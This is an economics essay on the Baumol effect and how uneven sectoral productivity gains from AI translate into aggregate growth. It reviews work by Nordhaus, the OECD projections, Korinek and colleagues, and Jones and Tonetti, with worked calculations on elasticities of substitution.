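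A slowdown this gradual is hard to see in the data. In their 2004 working paper, Ngai and Pissarides compared their own measure of American income per person since 1929 with the published series, which uses changing weights, and found the two virtually indistinguishable. So a roughly constant historical growth rate is weak evidence against the Baumol effect.

Oulton (2001), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, showed that Baumol's conclusion follows only if the stagnant industries produce final products. If they supply other firms, shifting resources towards them may raise aggregate productivity growth. Suppose that carmakers' own productivity grows by 2 percent a year, and that they spend a tenth of their costs on business services, where productivity grows by 0.5 percent. Total productivity growth in car production is then 2 percent plus a tenth of 0.5 percent, or 2.05 percent. If carmakers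 come to spend three-tenths of their costs on those services, the total rises to 2.15 percent, even though more people now work in the slower industry.

According to Ngai and Pissarides, Oulton's result requires an elasticity above one between the purchased services and the firm's own labour. Business services become cheaper relative to wages as their productivity rises, and the result holds only if firms respond by buying enough of them to increase their share of costs. The reversal also requires some productivity growth in those services. Without any, the total in the example would stay at 2 percent.

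### The American record

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) compared technologically stagnant and progressive industries in American data from 1948 to 2001. The stagnant industries clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative real output, while their share of the economy grew. The simple share rule predicts this combination when σ is between zero and one. The rule fails for the broader division between goods and services, but Nordhaus's grouping by technological progress is closer to the distinction in Baumol's theory.

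The evidence on employment is less uniform. Hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in progressive industries, as the theory predicts, but only outside manufacturing. One possible reason is that some manufactured products are close substitutes, so demand shifts toward those whose productivity grows faster. Foreign trade could have a similar effect, because an industry that becomes more productive can sell more abroad.

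Nordhaus also found that the shift towards stagnant industries tended to reduce overall productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that the nonlinearities behind the Baumol effect lowered cumulative American TFP growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014. Spread over 66 years, this is less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

Computer manufacturing had a much larger productivity gain. *Miracle or Myth?*, a presentation by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, identifies the American computer, electronics and optical products industry as the main source of the Baumol effect between 1995 and 2007. The industry's TFP rose to around nine times its initial level, while its share of value added fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. If nothing else had affected that share, the share rule would put σ at about 0.88. This is a rough figure for the demand for American computer products and weak evidence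 about σ in household consumption, because firms buy many of these products as equipment or components, and imports may have taken part of the market.

The industry's small size limited its contribution to aggregate growth. A ninefold gain in productivity, weighted by the industry's initial 2.2 percent share, raises aggregate output by about 5.0 percent. With σ set to 0.88, which reproduces the observed fall in that share, the two-sector formula gives about 4.4 percent. The Baumol effect therefore removed roughly an eighth of the contribution. Even if the industry had kept its initial share throughout, the gain would have added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth.

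## Projections of growth from uneven AI gains

Computer manufacturing was too small to change aggregate growth much, but the sectors that stand to gain most from AI are far larger. Finance, professional services, telecoms, information technology, and publishing and media account for about a quarter of the American economy, according to *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). To forecast AI's effect on growth, economists have to combine large gains in these sectors with small ones elsewhere, and the result can depend on the elasticity of substitution between sectors, σ.

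### How the OECD projections work

OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief have published such forecasts since 2024. They assume that AI raises productivity by 30 percent in each task it can help with, such as drafting a letter. They multiply this gain by the share of a sector's tasks that AI can speed up (its exposure) and by the share of firms that will use AI regularly in their core business ten years from now (adoption).

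The exposure figures come from ratings of individual tasks by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In the most exposed sectors, the language models of 2023 could significantly speed up about 50 percent of tasks, or 80 percent with additional software. In agriculture, mining and construction, the figures are about 10 and 30 percent. Filippucci and colleagues ranked finance and insurance first among 43 sectors, followed by information technology services and publishing. Agriculture came last, just below hotels and restaurants.

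Filippucci, Gal and Schief assume adoption rates of 23 or 40 percent, based on how quickly electricity, computers and the internet spread. At 80 percent exposure and 40 percent adoption, a sector's productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 9.6 percent, over ten years. At 10 percent exposure and 23 percent adoption, it rises by 0.7 percent. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) reports gains of up to 15–20 percent in knowledge-intensive services. By their formula, a sector with 80 percent exposure would need adoption above 60 percent to gain even 15 percent, so these figures presumably come from a scenario in which such sectors adopt AI faster than the rest.

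The last step is to aggregate the sectors using a model based on *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. Firms in this model buy from one another, so cheaper legal services also reduce the cost of building a house. Households have CES preferences over final products. The aggregate gain is the sum of the sectors' own gains, the savings they pass on to business customers, and the Baumol effect.

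In 2024, Filippucci and colleagues projected that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over the next decade. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) now project up to 0.9 points. Faster adoption probably explains much of the increase. The 2025 study of the G7 countries added a path modelled on the spread of mobile phones, in which adoption reaches about 60 percent in some countries by 2034. Raising adoption from 40 to 60 percent multiplies the first-order estimate by 1.5, which is also the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6.

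The projected gains also depend on a country's mix of sectors. In the G7 study, AI is projected to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where the five most exposed sectors account for only about 15 percent of the economy and firms are likely to adopt AI more slowly. These labour productivity gains are about 1.5 times as large as the gains in TFP because firms also invest in more capital. *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a later version that includes international trade, projects that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country.

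### When the Baumol effect matters

The 2024 projections include five scenarios, which differ in what AI can do, in demand, and in whether labour and capital can move between sectors.

| Scenario | σ | Labour and capital | Baumol effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% adoption | close to one | move freely | small |
| 40% adoption, more capable AI | close to one | move freely | small |
| The same, but knowledge-intensive sectors adopt faster | very low | stay in place | negative |
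| Productivity doubles in a few of the most exposed sectors | very low | stay in place | removes a third of the gain |
| AI combined with robotics | very low | stay in place | none |

The 2024 column and accompanying slides describe σ only in words, as "close to one" or "very low", and the column's text quantifies the Baumol effect only for the scenario of concentrated gains. In the 2026 article, Filippucci and colleagues conclude that the effect stays small if either σ is large enough or labour and capital can move freely.

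A simplified economy, in which firms do not buy from one another, shows why. Suppose a quarter of spending goes to sectors where productivity rises by 20 percent, while productivity elsewhere rises by 2 percent. These figures are roughly the extremes of the OECD projections. The table gives the increase in real output, calculated with the formulas used earlier for a tenfold gain. In the last two columns, productivity in the fast sectors doubles instead.

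| σ | 20% gain, workers move | 20% gain, workers stay | Doubling, workers move | Doubling, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 6.0% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 4.4% | 16.6% | 5.3% |

With a 20 percent gain and mobile workers, σ again makes little difference. The Baumol effect becomes serious only if demand is very inelastic and workers cannot leave the improving sectors. Complete immobility is an extreme assumption over ten years, since many workers retire and others choose their first jobs in that time. For gains of the size the OECD projects, the disputed value of σ in consumption therefore matters much less than adoption and exposure.

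### Newer evidence on the gain per task

The assumed gain of 30 percent per task comes from trials of early tools. Filippucci and colleagues list seven studies, with experiments run from 2020 to 2023, of products such as ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The average gain was 37 percent, or 31 percent without the studies of coding. But some studies measured time saved, and a worker who needs 40 percent less time per task can complete 67 percent more tasks per hour. When Filippucci and colleagues convert all the results to output, the average rises to 57 percent, or 41 percent without coding. They consider their assumption of 30 percent relatively conservative.

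*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, uses more recent field trials and data from firms at the frontier. Its starting values for mid-2026 correspond to gains of 35 to 57 percent per task. It also cites an estimate, based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, that implies roughly a fivefold gain. Sector gains in the OECD formula are proportional to the gain per task, so replacing 30 percent with 57 percent would nearly double every sector's gain.

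Evidence from whole firms and the whole economy is harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found, from a survey of nearly 750 American executives, that AI had raised labour productivity more in some sectors than in others. American productivity growth has also increased from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. But Syverson (2026) points out that this acceleration began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and when workers were changing jobs and founding businesses more often. AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration.

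### Substitution between tasks

The elasticity in the OECD scenarios measures how readily consumers substitute between the outputs of different sectors. Several other projections depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks in production, which measures how easily producers can replace one kind of work with another. For example, if AI reads a hospital's scans at almost no cost, staff still have to change dressings, which limits the hospital's gain whatever patients prefer to buy. The consumption elasticity, σ, then affects how spending shifts between hospital care and other purchases. The same CES formula can describe both kinds of substitution, but a low elasticity in one does not imply a low elasticity in the other.

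Korinek and colleagues model the whole economy as one CES combination of tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5 in every scenario. This value goes back to a 2019 study by Anders Humlum of three broad occupation groups, and other estimates range from below one to above one. The model also applies 0.5 to different instances of the same task, so in the model a contract that AI reviews is a poor substitute for one that a lawyer reviews. An elasticity of 0.5 seems too low here for clients who care only about the result.

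In the model, the first-order gain in TFP is the product of labour's share of income (60 percent), the share of tasks that AI affects, the fraction of those tasks done with AI, and the logarithm of the gain per task. In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent by 2030. The exact solution is 2.9 percent.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
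| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when using AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because automated work needs additional capital, such as computers. Korinek and colleagues present these scenarios as results of different assumptions and don't assign them probabilities. All three scenarios use the same elasticity, so the twentyfold range in GDP comes entirely from assumptions about AI and how disruptive it is for workers.

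Their robustness checks vary the supply of capital and the flexibility of wages but not the elasticity. Solving their equations for the extreme scenario with full employment, and without AI's small effect on research, gives a GDP gain of 42 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, 43 percent at 0.5 and 50 percent as the elasticity approaches one. Even in a scenario where GDP grows by 15 percent a year, the elasticity matters less than the assumptions about AI. AI does 30 percent of all tasks in this scenario and slightly more than doubles productivity in them, well short of the very large gains at which a low elasticity becomes decisive.

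The published figure of 32.4 percent is lower than 43 percent mainly because displaced workers take time to find new jobs. The model divides workers into cognitive occupations, which AI affects, and all others. In the extreme scenario, pay in the other occupations is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, while pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower. Workers therefore have a strong reason to switch occupations, but unemployment still reaches 11.9 percent.

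### Why unlimited software might add only 2 percent

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an even lower elasticity between tasks, 0.3. They derive it from studies of substitution between capital and labour, most of which find values well below one. When wages rise, firms use more machines, partly by shifting between tasks and partly by automating additional ones. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, so it should be an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

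They find further support in spending on computers. The number of transistors on a chip has risen by a factor of about 50 million since the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. One would expect this if computing and other inputs are complements, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them is below one.

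Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI made all the tasks that software now performs infinitely productive. If software accounts for a share s of GDP and the output of all other tasks stays the same, GDP is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(e/(1−e))

where e is the elasticity between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is one, so GDP rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. The gain is 0.7 percent at an elasticity of 0.25 and 6 percent at 0.75. Once software is free and unlimited, output depends on everything else that production requires, and the example assumes that there is no more of that than before.

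With an elasticity of 0.3, the same formula gives a gain of a little under 20 percent for unlimited productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP. The formula matches the earlier ceiling on output when workers stay in the improving sector, and the result depends heavily on holding other tasks fixed. If the people and equipment that AI frees were equally useful elsewhere, the exponent would be 1/(1 − e), and GDP would rise by 78 percent. For software, the same change would raise the gain only from 0.9 to 2.9 percent. Actual gains would probably lie between the two cases, since a programmer can retrain as an electrician but not immediately.

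Both calculations leave out the possibility that AI takes over additional tasks. Jones and Tonetti include it in a growth model where automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. In their model, if machines continue to improve at the average pace of American business since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income would then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

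Jones and Tonetti call the acceleration slow in both cases and attribute this to "weak links", the slowly improving tasks that people still perform. If AI performed 95 percent of tasks with unlimited productivity but could never do the last 5 percent, output would be about 3.6 times as high at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. The elasticity is 0.3 in both cases, so the large difference between them comes from how fast machines improve.

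The historical evidence behind the slower case is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, this lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

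### Whether σ or the set of stagnant sectors will change

Estimates of σ come from past spending, so they cannot account for products that AI has not yet made possible. Parents who would not replace a tutor with a textbook might accept an AI tutor, just as many listeners accepted recordings in place of concerts. If AI creates enough such substitutes, spending could move away from stagnant services even though it moved towards them in the past.

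Jones and Tonetti instead treat new technology as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor, but the task is still tilling. On this view, an AI tutor raises productivity in teaching without changing the elasticity between teaching and other tasks. This is a reason to use a constant elasticity, but much of the objection still stands, because teaching would no longer be stagnant. The view also leaves open whether families would accept the new procedure as equivalent to the old one.

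Robots might also bring rapid productivity growth to sectors that need manual work. In the OECD's robotics scenario, the Baumol effect disappears even though demand is inelastic and workers cannot move between sectors. This happens because the sectors least exposed to language models, such as agriculture, have more routine manual work, so robots make the gains more even. But the scenario assumes that 40 percent of firms adopt the combined technology within ten years, and its measure of robot exposure covers only occupations with a lot of routine manual work. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep doing some less routine jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, which is largely why they do not extend it beyond 2030.

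Another objection is that past spending shares may not show which activities are essential. Software's 2 percent of GDP could reflect its low price rather than its importance, just as households spend little on drinking water. The CES formula already allows for this. When the elasticity is below one, a cheap necessity has a small spending share, which would rise sharply if the necessity became scarce. Making it cheaper adds little because people already have most of what they need. The objection is stronger when AI can do tasks that existing software cannot, because current software spending does not measure their value. In that case, the calculation for all cognitive work is a better guide than the one for software.

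AI may also raise productivity in some of the stagnant services that Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi identified but not in others. Education, health care and real estate are among the ten sectors most exposed to AI in the OECD ranking, while hotels and restaurants are second from the bottom. If AI raises productivity in schools and hospitals, the remaining stagnant sectors will make up a smaller part of the economy than stagnant sectors did in the past. But high exposure does not guarantee productivity gains. AI may write a teacher's lesson plans and a nurse's notes without reducing the time that pupils and patients need from them, and the elasticity between tasks would then limit productivity growth within these sectors.
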